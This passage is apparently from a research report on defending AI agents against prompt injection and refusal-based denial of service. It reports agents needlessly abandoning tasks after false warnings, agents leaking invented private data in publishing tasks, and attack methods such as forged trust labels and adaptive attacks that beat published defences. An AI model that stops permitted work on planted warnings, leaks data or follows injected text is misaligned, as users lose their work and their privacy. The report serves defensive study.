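The figures for GPT-5.4 understate the effect of the caution instruction. A pair counts as needless abstention only if the model completed the original task, and the instruction made GPT-5.4 fail more of the originals. It completed about 45 with ordinary instructions and about 36 with the caution instruction. As a share of the originals it completed, its needless abstentions rose from roughly 31% to 58%.

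The added instruction required the models to look for any sign of risk, including holds and compliance notices, and to stop and ask the user if they found one. It didn't require them to consider who had written the notice. When Gemini stopped, it was more or less following the developer's instruction. The large increases are therefore mainly evidence against this kind of instruction, which a developer might well write with good intentions. With ordinary instructions, the false warning stopped between a tenth and just over a quarter of the tasks, and those results are better evidence about the models' own judgement.

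In one example, DeepSeek reviewed a file of software metrics with the caution instruction. It noticed that the file's record was marked "approved" and listed no restrictions. It told the user about the contradiction but wrote that it had "treated the visible banner as authoritative".

### Loud warnings and plain facts

Xiao also tested whether the wording of a warning matters when the agent really should stop. Both versions concerned a document that the agent was not supposed to distribute because of a lawsuit. One was a warning in capitals that prohibited any use of the document. The other gave the facts, such as the case number and the date the legal department put the document on hold.

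| Model | Stopped at the explicit warning | Stopped at the plain facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% |

If this is typical, an attacker can stop an agent with a loud false warning while a quiet description of a real problem fails to stop it. But the test used only seven pairs of tasks. DeepSeek's result is about as strong as seven pairs can give. If wording made no difference and each pair were equally likely to go either way, all seven would point in the same direction with this probability:

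2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

The differences for GPT-5.4 and Gemini could easily be due to chance. In a second set of seven tasks, about publishing documents, DeepSeek showed no difference between the two versions, and Gemini stopped slightly more often with the plain version. Only the explicit version directly ordered the agent to stop, so the models may have been reacting to that order rather than to the alarming words.

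### Checking a warning before obeying it

As a defence, Xiao gave the agents a rule for deciding whether to believe a warning. Each record carried a label saying how trustworthy its source was, and the agent had to work through these steps:

1. If a warning comes from a verified or official source, stop and report it.
2. If it comes only from an untrusted source, look for confirmation in the official records or in the content itself.
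3. If the records confirm the risk, or the document really does contain something harmful to disclose, stop, however untrustworthy the source of the warning.
4. If nothing confirms it, continue with the task. The agent may still mention the warning to the user.

The table shows how often the agents completed a task despite the false warning. There were 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

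| Model and tasks | Ordinary instructions | Caution first | Checking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, analysis | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, analysis | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, analysis | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, publishing | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, publishing | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, publishing | 81% | 38% | 75% |

Xiao mostly compares the checking rule with the caution instruction, and the rule improves every result in that comparison. The gain over ordinary instructions is much smaller. DeepSeek improved by 20 percentage points on analysis tasks, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini did slightly worse on publishing tasks with the rule than without it. With 16 tasks, a difference of 6 points is a single task. In these tests, the rule helped mostly by avoiding the damage that the caution instruction did. A developer who was about to add such an instruction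 would do better to add the checking rule instead, but one who had added neither would gain less from it.

The rule held up fairly well when Xiao forged the label to make the false warning look official. In the analysis tasks, abstention stayed at 0% for DeepSeek, fell from 27% to 20% for GPT-5.4, and rose from 0% to 7% for Gemini. This was probably because the agents could still compare the warning with the official records. In the publishing tasks, the forged label raised Gemini's abstention rate from 25% to 38%. When Xiao changed the records themselves to show a hold, the agents stopped in at least 93% of the analysis tasks. Stopping was correct given the evidence they had, but it means the rule can't help against an attacker who can edit the records.

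A rule that makes agents more willing to continue could also make them careless with real secrets. Xiao tested this with documents that contained invented health records and identity numbers, and a note from an untrusted source saying so. These are the numbers of leaks in seven cases:

| Model and tasks | Ordinary instructions | Checking rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, analysis | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, analysis | 0 | 0 |
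| DeepSeek V4 Pro, publishing | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, publishing | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, publishing | 4 | 1 |

The numbers are too small to show whether the rule makes leaks more or less common. But agents leaked private data in the publishing tasks both with the rule and without it, so the rule is no substitute for a separate control on what an agent may send out.

Most of the experiments ran each task only once. Xiao repeated the 15 analysis tasks three times with GPT-5.4, which completed 64% of them with ordinary instructions and 31% with the caution instruction. These rates were close to the first results. GPT-5.4 also judged whether each agent's final reply, including its own, counted as a success. A different judge might have given somewhat different rates.

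The most important limit is that Xiao supplied the labels, which were always right except in the forgery test. A company using the rule would have to work out which records came from its staff and which from outsiders, and keep track of this when someone pastes a supplier's email into an official document.

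## 2023 to 2026: keeping instructions apart from the text a model reads

Xiao's checking rule works only if the software can tell an agent who wrote each warning. Most defences against prompt injection similarly aim to make a model follow the user and the developer but not the author of a web page. Some mark the outside text, some train the model to treat it differently, and some take the important decisions away from the model.

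### Marking outside text

The easiest approach is to change the text rather than the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calls this spotlighting and describes three versions. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the outside text. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a marker. Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads. In each version, the system prompt explains how the text has been altered and tells the model not to follow any instructions in it.

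The Microsoft researchers tested this on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an order to reply with a single keyword and nothing else. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer, so the test in effect measured how often a user would lose the summary they had asked for.

Without a defence, at least half of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries succeeded. Delimiting roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about the documents, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four ordinary language tasks, but encoding did, because the model made decoding mistakes. The more capable GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

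An attacker who learns the marker used in delimiting can put a copy in the page, so that the rest of the page seems to come from the developer. Hines and colleagues suggest choosing a new random marker for every request. The chance of guessing a marker of k characters from a set of N is 1/Nᵏ, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. A secret marker prevents forgery, but the model may still follow instructions in correctly marked text.

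Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. Google's tests on its Gemini models, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), offer a partial explanation. Google inserted a marker every eight characters in the parts of an email that an attacker could control. The markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to interpret it as an instruction. At least some of the benefit may therefore come from garbling the attack rather than from showing the model where the outside text begins and ends.

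### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI tried to build the distinction between instructions and other text into the model. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the developer's system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and finally the results of tools such as web searches.

A model should still follow lower-ranking instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranking ones. A car dealer's chatbot, for example, should agree to speak Spanish if a user asks, but not to sell a car for $1. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both kinds of instruction. When two instructions conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranking one. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page or other tool result as a conflict.

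Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues left out of the training. The model also refused more harmless requests in two tests, one with innocent questions about the system message and one with requests that looked like attacks. This matters for denial of service because the model is meant to refuse when it can't simply ignore a conflicting instruction, so an attacker who can create such a conflict can make it refuse.

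The ranking also depends on the surrounding software labeling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives text with a privileged label more influence, so a program that gives a web page such a label by mistake strengthens any attack planted in the page. More levels would allow finer distinctions, such as between a company's own files and a stranger's email, but they are hard to teach. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels and notes that no earlier published method had gone beyond three or four.

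### Separate inputs for instructions and data

StruQ and SecAlign, two of the defences that Shafran and colleagues tested against blocker documents, make a simpler distinction between the developer's instruction and everything else.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) has the developer submit the instruction and the data separately. A program then joins them with reserved tokens as separators, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an outsider can't forge a separator. The researchers also trained the model to ignore extra instructions hidden in the data. In tests on two open models, Llama and Mistral, every type of hand-written attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. An automated search that used a copy of Llama still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97% without the defence.

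Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought that StruQ's training left something out. For an input x that contains an attack, StruQ adjusts the model to reduce

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the right reply, y. This makes the right reply more likely, but a language model can produce countless different replies, so the one the attacker wants may not become much less likely. SecAlign shows the model both replies and trains it to prefer the right one. Hand-written attacks then never succeeded on any of five models, and automated searches mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. The training had included only two simple kinds of attack, so the model had learned more than a list of known tricks.

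Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues also set a useful standard for success, which requires the model to carry out the original task despite the attack. A detector that spots the attack and refuses to answer doesn't meet it.

### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew about each defence and kept adjusting their attacks to beat it. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In the new tests, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

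| Defence | Success of fixed or hand-written attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Under 2% | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign, a larger model with an improved version of the training | 2% | 96% |

(StruQ's first figure comes from its own developers' tests.)

Separate detectors, which look for attacks in a model's input or output, did little better. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. More than 500 people competed to break the defences, and on a selection of the tasks they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time.

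Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and let them see the result of each attempt. Someone who plants text in a web page and waits for a stranger's agent gets much less feedback, but they can practise first on their own copy or account, then put a version that works on many pages. The high success rates are therefore good evidence that none of these defences is dependable, though they don't reliably predict how often an average planted text will succeed.

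### How models judge who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for these failures. Chat software labels each piece of text with a role, such as system, user or tool. The researchers wanted to know whether the model's internal activity reflected those labels.

They put the same passages of ordinary web text inside different role labels, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. But on real conversations, it responded strongly to style. When text sounded like a user's request but had a tool label, the probe assigned the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model. The probability for the correct role, tool, never exceeded 20%.

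The probe's readings also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as the user's words, and 70% when it registered most strongly. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' prediction that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models can really tell roles apart.

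This is compatible with Panthi and colleagues' finding that markers around pasted text helped 19 of 20 models, because nobody in that test was trying to imitate the user. A label can help a model sort honest text and still fail when an attacker's text sounds like somebody else's. Ye and colleagues tested only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may keep roles apart better.

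Commercial models resist attacks better than they used to. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, tested in about 600 scenarios, failed to resist 29% of attacks, or 11% with added safeguards. Willison called a failure rate of one in ten "really bad". By July 2026 Opus 5 failed to resist 3.7% of attacks without added safeguards and 0% with them, though this was a different test, set in a browser.

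These results don't show why the models improved. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly memorise what attacks look like, and training on more attacks would raise scores that way too. They warn that if a model learns in this way to treat requests to upload files as suspicious, it will sometimes refuse a legitimate one from the user.

### Why the database fix doesn't carry over

Chen, Piet and colleagues modelled StruQ on the solution to SQL injection. In that solution, the developer sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, and the database never runs the text as a command.

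David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests a similar fix exists for language models. StruQ supports this argument, because the developer submits two inputs but the program joins them before they reach the model, which then relies on its training to keep them separate. The adaptive attacks show that this separation is much weaker than the one a database guarantees.

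David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its powers for them. David C advises assuming that the model will be tricked and using ordinary software to limit the damage. One simple rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not open private files.

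The rule protects well against theft, but it doesn't help a user whose assistant stops, because a stranger needs no privileges to send an email that stops the assistant.

### Fixing the steps in advance

If a model can't reliably ignore outside text, it is safer to have it choose the steps of a job before any such text arrives. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early version of this design with two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. The privileged model never reads the quarantined model's output and refers to it only by a name, such as "email summary 1".

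In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out that this leaves a gap. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and planted text in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model would then send the document there without reading the planted text.

Their own system, CaMeL, is meant to close that gap. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Special software runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Any value computed from an untrusted one is also untrusted. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against a set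 of rules.

### Summarising a page and emailing the summary

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a council's page about bin collections and email the summary to Ana, whose address is in the request. A CaMeL-style plan might look like this:

```
page = fetch(page_address)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
send_email(to=ana_address, body=summary)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before anyone fetches the page. When the program runs, `page` gets an untrusted tag because it comes from outside, and `summary` gets one too. Ana's address is trusted because the user supplied it. If the rule for email is that the recipient must be trusted, the message goes out. If the user had asked the assistant to write to whatever address the page gave, that address would be untrusted, and the software could ask the user to approve it before sending the message.

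If the page contains planted text, the results depend on what the attacker wants:

| Aim of the planted text | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the summary to a stranger | Fails, because the recipient comes from the user |
| Delete a file or read the user's email | Fails, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools |
| Change what the summary tells Ana | Can succeed |
| Pass an instruction on to Ana's own assistant | Can succeed, because the summary can carry it |
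| Make the quarantined model decline to summarise | Can succeed, and Ana gets a refusal or no email |

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using formal definitions of such systems. Planted text can't add a tool call to a fixed plan, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a drafted email reply that carries another injection to the user's colleagues.

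A plan that branches on the quarantined model's output can leak private data. Suppose the plan takes one step if the model returns yes and another if it returns no. Planted text could make the answer depend on something in the user's private notes, and an outsider who could see which step followed would learn something about those notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags don't prevent this if they track values through the program but not the choices those values cause.

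### What a fixed plan costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common set of tests for agents. It also notes that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a large company would have to write and maintain rules for hundreds of tools. Willison worries that people who see too many requests for approval will start to approve everything.

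Fixed plans suit email better than work on a graphical screen, where an agent usually looks at each window before deciding what to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) handles this by planning for many possibilities in advance. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. A later design from *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) merges five candidate plans into one program. It completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for the earlier system. The fixed plan may not be the only cause of the failures, because two of the small models that operate the screen in such systems completed only 24% and 29% of a standard set of tasks without a fixed plan.

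*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a plan as a guide instead of a strict script. Ordinary software approves any action that clearly matches the plan. A language model helps assess the rest, and the system can approve them, block them or ask the user. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 87.63% of tasks when there was no attack, and 0.34% of attacks succeeded. The drawback of this flexibility is that a language model again helps judge doubtful actions, which CaMeL's design avoids. Liang and colleagues also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the system, but those attackers got only one attempt each.

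### Do these defences prevent a stop?

Separating instructions from the text a model reads helps when an attack only works if the model obeys the planted text, such as an order to reply with a single word or to give up. Hines and colleagues found that even simple marking of the text can defeat crude instructions.

These defenses help less when the planted text contains no instruction. SecAlign did well against Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents, but StruQ mostly made the gibberish ones more effective. Ranking instructions also doesn't protect against a passage that merely suggests the answer is unknown.

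Even a model that ignored every instruction on every web page would have stopped at Anthropic's test string, because the filter matches the string whether or not the model obeys instructions. A safety classifier that reacts to text about weapons can stop such a model in the same way.

Two of the designs might help with strings for other reasons. Datamarking and encoding change the outside text, so a filter that saw only the changed version would no longer match a fixed string. A classifier that can decode the text or interpret it despite the markers would still flag it, and a filter on replies might too if the model wrote the string out. CaMeL can limit how much of a task a stop blocks. In the bins example, a string on the page would reach only the quarantined model, not the privileged one. The summary would fail, but if the user had also asked for an unrelated calendar entry, the program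 could still create it. An ordinary agent keeps everything in one context, so the string could block every later step.

Some defences make stops more likely. Nasr and colleagues describe detectors that replace a flagged answer with a standard refusal, so an outsider who can trigger the detector can block the answer. The usual scores can hide this problem. Liang and colleagues combine security and usefulness in one figure:

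score = (1 − attack success rate) × share of tasks completed without an attack

On AgentLure, another set of tests, SIEVE let 5.94% of attacks succeed and completed 97.5% of tasks when there was no attack, which gives a score of about 92%. A system that completed the same share of normal tasks but shut down whenever it found planted text would score 97.5%, because no attack would achieve its goal, even though anyone could stop it with a single suspicious sentence. Liang and colleagues also measure how many tasks the agent completes during an attack, which is the figure to check for denial of service.

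### A test trigger outside the text

Developers still need a way to test refusals, but the trigger doesn't have to be text that the model reads.

A request to a model typically contains settings, such as a limit on the length of the reply, as well as a conversation. It also carries a key, a secret code that identifies the developer's account. Suppose a provider added a setting that triggered a practice refusal. The provider's ordinary software would check the key, read the setting and return the refusal. A fetched page would arrive as part of the conversation, so nothing written on it could change the setting.

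A halfway solution, close to what the commenter on Tildes suggested for Claude, would keep the text trigger but ignore it in tool results. The table shows who could set off each version:

| Person | Text trigger that works anywhere | Text trigger that works only in prompts | Separate request setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user of the developer's chatbot | Yes | Yes | Only if the program lets users change the setting |
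| The author of a page or file the model reads | Yes | Only if the program pastes the text into a prompt | No |
| Someone who steals the developer's key | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only in the thief's own requests |

For the halfway version, ordinary software could check the label on each message. Models' confusion about roles wouldn't matter, because the software wouldn't use how the text sounded. This would still depend on the program labeling the text correctly.

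The telephone network's solution works for practice refusals because they are simple commands that the provider's software can carry out without understanding language. But a real safety classifier has to read the conversation to judge it, so moving the test trigger out of the text would not stop planted text from setting off a real refusal.

Developers could also undo the protection by accident. Many coding agents read configuration files from the project they are working on. If an agent copied its request settings from such a file, the author of a public project could switch on the practice refusal for everyone who opened it with that agent.

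## 2026: keeping a service running when a model stops

Planted text can still set off a real safety classifier, so developers have to plan what their programs will do when a model stops. The AI companies' advice mostly covers harmless requests that a classifier blocks by mistake, but much of it also applies when planted text causes the block.

### What Anthropic advises

When a classifier blocks a request to one of the Claude Fable models in Anthropic's own apps, the app normally sends the request to a less capable Opus model and shows a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the safeguards as intentionally broad. They check everything the model reads, including search results and files, so text that the user never typed can cause the switch. If the user has turned switching off, a block pauses the chat instead.

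Developers who use Claude through the API have to set up the switch themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and the company's page on streaming refusals, as they stood in November 2026, recommend roughly these steps:

1. Check the stop reason of every reply, since a refusal arrives as a successful response (HTTP status 200) and not as an error.
2. Throw away any partial answer, because the classifier may have cut it off in the middle.
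3. Send the request to a different Claude model.
4. Stay on the model that accepted the request, since the offending text is still in the history.
5. To go back to the first model, remove or reword the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history.

A program can miss a refusal if it checks only the stop reason. In Managed Agents, an Anthropic product for developers, a refused turn can have the same stop reason as one that ended normally. Anthropic tells developers to also check a second field, but that field can be empty on a refused turn, so the program has to check both.

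A refusal usually names a category too:

| Category | Model that takes over from Fable in the apps | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Developing competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | None | Yes |
| Other harms | Not listed | No |

The category can help a developer spot planted text. If a bakery's customer service bot starts getting refusals about cybersecurity, the cause is probably something it read. But the category doesn't identify the passage. With 40 fetched pages in the context, the developer could remove half of them, try again, and keep halving the group that could contain the passage. That takes at most six rounds if only one page triggers refusals and it does so every time.

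In the simplest setup, Anthropic chooses the second model. Developers can instead list up to three models for the API to try in order. Claude Haiku 5.5 and batch jobs don't have this fallback, and helper agents started by a main agent need their own settings. If the second model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit (the most requests an account may send in a given time), the developer gets the refusal.

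After a switch, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. This avoids a predictable refusal on every turn, but one planted passage can then leave someone with a weaker model for much of a long job.

### How OpenAI and Google report a block

The companies report blocks differently, and each has more than one method:

| Interface | What the program receives | Where it finds the reason |
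|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | A successful response, sometimes with partial text | Stop reason and category |
| OpenAI, refusal | A response with a separate refusal field | The text in that field |
| OpenAI, content filter | A response that may be incomplete | Finish reason |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity safeguards | An error, sometimes partway through a reply | Error code |
| Google's older interface | A successful response with no text | Block reason for a prompt, finish reason for a reply |
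| Google's newer interface | An HTTP 400 error | Error code |

The first two OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, which advises developers to check for refusals and filtered replies separately. A program that checks only the refusal field could treat an incomplete answer as complete.

With Google's older interface, the main risk is an empty reply. Google's *Safety and content filters* says that a filter clears the content of a blocked response, so a program that tries to read the text gets nothing. If the filter blocks the prompt, the list of replies is missing, according to Google's *Process blocked responses*. A 2024 answer in the *FinishReason* thread on Google's developer forum confirms that the status code is still 200.

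Google's newer interface does the opposite and returns an error. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the error's code shows whether the cause was a safety filter, a suspected jailbreak, prohibited content or a blocklist. Ordinary error monitoring will catch this, so the design is safer for developers who forget to check for refusals. But an operator who sees more 400 errors may first look for a bug, because that status normally means something is wrong with the request.

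OpenAI may also suspend a customer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an entire organisation can temporarily lose access to models that OpenAI considers a high or critical cybersecurity risk if suspicious activity exceeds a certain threshold. If the developer sends an identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar system for biology and chemistry, in which OpenAI can block an identifier but currently cannot unblock it.

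Neither page explains whether text in a fetched document counts as suspicious activity. If it does, a stranger might cause a suspension by planting text in a document that a company's assistant fetches, which would be far worse than a refusal. Identifiers would limit the damage to one user, but that user could be the victim of the planted text.

OpenAI also advises users as if the problem were in their own request. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests trying again with a narrower request and only the necessary context. This would work against planted text if the user happened to leave out the page containing it, but they may have no reason to suspect that page.

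### Other measures and their weaknesses

Removing a known string before the model reads it is easy and dependable. Both Frichette and Olejnik recommended this for Anthropic's test string, and the operator of the Wikipedia agent did it. But a filter can't remove a string that nobody has listed, and a classifier that responds to meaning can be triggered by many different wordings of a request for a weapon. The filter must also cover every route into the context. The filter that TomWikiAssist submitted to NanoClaw checks fetched pages and search results, so text that arrives another way, such as in an email, might get past it.

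TomWikiAssist also suggested fetching pages in a separate process. If that process stops, the reasoning process never receives the page. However, an ordinary download program would have passed on Anthropic's string with the rest of the page, because only Claude's system reacted to it. The separation helps if a model in the fetching process reads the page and stops at the string, as a quarantined model would. The developer then pays for another model, and the main agent still has to manage without the page.

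Giving each document its own context keeps a refusal on one from affecting the others, but it also keeps the model from comparing them. A contract may look fine until someone reads it beside its appendix. Some documents therefore have to share a context, where a refusal on one can stop work on the rest. Frichette's advice to keep histories short has a similar drawback, since an agent that drops old text loses useful findings along with planted passages.

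Anthropic recommends counting refusals and replies from fallback models separately, and raising an alarm when the two counts differ. If a service has 300 refusals in a day and a second model answers 290 of those requests, the other ten got no answer. But if planted text pushes 300 requests onto a weaker model and it answers all of them, the counts match and no alarm goes off. The operator therefore needs to watch the number of refusals as well, preferably for each customer. Frichette also suggests isolating any session that keeps getting refusals until someone has cleaned it up.

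An alarm can't count a switch to another model if the AI company hides it. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when the company began sending suspicious requests in its coding tool Codex to a less capable model, only a test version of the command-line program showed a notice at first, though the request logs named the model that answered. In June 2026 Anthropic dropped a policy of limiting Claude's help with some AI development requests without telling the user. Willison reports that Anthropic apologised and made these requests visibly fall back to another model. Alarms can also miss refusals that a model writes in its own words.

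As a last resort, a service can handle the input without a language model. Frichette lists stored content, a fixed rule or a person as substitutes, and Cohen recommends that malware scanners send refused files to conventional analysis, an isolated test computer or a person. However, a fixed rule can't replace a model that reads contracts, and human review is slow. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each document, an attacker can create 25 hours of work by submitting 500 documents that cause refusals.

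### One bad document in a batch of 1,000

Suppose a company has a model check 1,000 supplier documents against its rules. Document 400 contains text that always makes the model refuse, and the program doesn't use a fallback model. The other 999 documents would all pass the check.

In one design, the program adds the documents to a single conversation one at a time and never resets it. In the other, it starts a new conversation for each document:

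| Design | Checked | Not checked | What the final report shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared history | 399 | 601 | 399 passed, 601 incomplete |
| A separate context for each document | 999 | 1 | 999 passed, 1 incomplete |
| Separate contexts, refusal counts as a pass | 999 | 1 | 1,000 passed |
| One shared history, refusal counts as a pass | 399 | 601 | 1,000 passed |

With a shared history, the loss depends on where the bad document comes. If there are N documents and the bad one is number k, then

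documents lost = N − k + 1

If the bad document is equally likely to be at any position, the average loss is (N + 1)/2, or about 500 documents. The program could avoid nearly all of this loss by removing document 400 after the refusal and continuing. The bad document would be easy to guess because it was the last one added.

Few companies would put 1,000 documents in one history. At 2,000 tokens each, the history would grow to 2 million tokens, and the model would read about a billion tokens in total because it rereads the earlier documents each time one is added. Giving each document its own context would need only about 2 million tokens in total, plus a copy of the instructions for each document. Groups of 50 are more plausible, with an average loss of about 25 documents.

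The outcome in the third row may be worse than losing 601 documents openly, even though its measured loss is the smallest, with one document unread and no work to redo. Whoever put the text in document 400 may have done it to avoid the check, and the company now has a report that the document passed. A developer could easily build this version by accident, because Anthropic's batch service lists refused items as succeeded. To recover, the program has to look for the refusal code in each result, collect the refused items and send them to another model.

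### Why no answer means an incomplete check

A scanner needs at least three possible results: pass, fail and incomplete. Otherwise a refusal may count as a pass, as it could in Olejnik's hypothetical review system.

The safer rule is to record a pass only if the reply ended normally and contains a result for every check the program requested. OpenAI's Structured Outputs can help, because it makes a model's answers follow a format the developer defines. The format should have a field for each check, since a single list of problems could be empty because the model found none. A refusal doesn't have to fit the format, and a reply that breaks off may lack some of the required fields. The rule catches missing answers, but not false ones from a model that follows a planted instruction to mark every check as passed.

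Recording a refusal as a failure can also make a model look less capable than it is, for example in a test of hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains Inspect, software for testing AI models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a refused task typically scores zero by default, the same as a failed attempt. Inspect can be set to report refusals as errors instead, but by default the first refusal then ends the whole test. Unless the tester also sets Inspect to continue after errors, one bad item in 1,000 could stop everything after it, as in the shared history.

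How a service should handle an incomplete item depends on the harm the item could do. A shop could publish an unchecked product description, but a software library should hold back an unchecked package. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to block the action when no review is available. This lets an attacker cause delays, but that is usually better than letting them get the action approved.

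### What retries and fallbacks cost

Sometimes the safeguard was right. A program that responds to every refusal by trying another model may eventually get an answer that nobody should have had. Suppose each of three models has a safeguard that misses 5% of dangerous requests, and the safeguards make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one lets a dangerous request through is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

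Real safeguards probably miss many of the same requests, so the true increase would be smaller.

Anthropic corrected this kind of mistake in Claude Code, which companies can set up to check requests against their own policies. Earlier versions could re-send a request that had failed such a check, sometimes to a fallback model. Anthropic stopped this because the request was denied for its content, which switching models doesn't change.

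Switching to another model after a classifier refusal is easier to defend. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what the model can do, so a request that is too risky for Fable may be acceptable for a less capable Opus model, which has its own safeguards. A developer who chains models from several companies can't assume that the later models are less capable or that anyone chose their safeguards with the earlier refusal in mind.

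Retries can also repeat actions. If an agent sends an email and then loses its connection, running the whole request again might send the email twice. Claude Code avoids this by keeping Claude's completed tool calls and continuing from their results. Developers who write their own retries after a refusal need a similar precaution.

Then there is the bill. Anthropic can store text that a model has already processed in a prompt cache, which makes it cheaper to read again. Each model has its own cache, so a switch means storing the conversation again. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, put the price of writing to the cache at 1.25 or 2 times the normal reading price, depending on how long the cache lasts. Reading from it costs 10% of the normal price. For a history of 200,000 tokens and a normal price of $5 per million, that comes to:

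| How the second model gets the history | Cost |
|---|---|
| Normal reading, no cache | $1.00 |
| Writing to the cache | $1.25 or $2.00 |
| Reading from the cache | $0.10 |

Anthropic offers a credit that reduces the cost of switching models to the price of reading from the cache. The automatic fallback applies the credit, but developers who write their own retries have to claim it within five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. An agent that waits for a person to approve the switch could easily miss the deadline. Batch jobs and refusals from Claude Haiku 5.5 don't qualify for the credit.

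The refusal may cost money too. In June 2026, Anthropic made refusals before any output free and didn't count them against rate limits, according to that month's version of its *Refusals and fallback*. By November, they all counted against rate limits, and Anthropic charged for three of the five categories to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the categories in which it measures few false positives, but a low average does little to help a developer whose agent keeps reading a poisoned page. That developer may pay for every refusal, and the refused requests use up capacity that other customers need.

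Inspect leaves the charge for such a refusal out of its cost estimate when a fallback model answers, so a spending limit based on the estimate would take effect too late.
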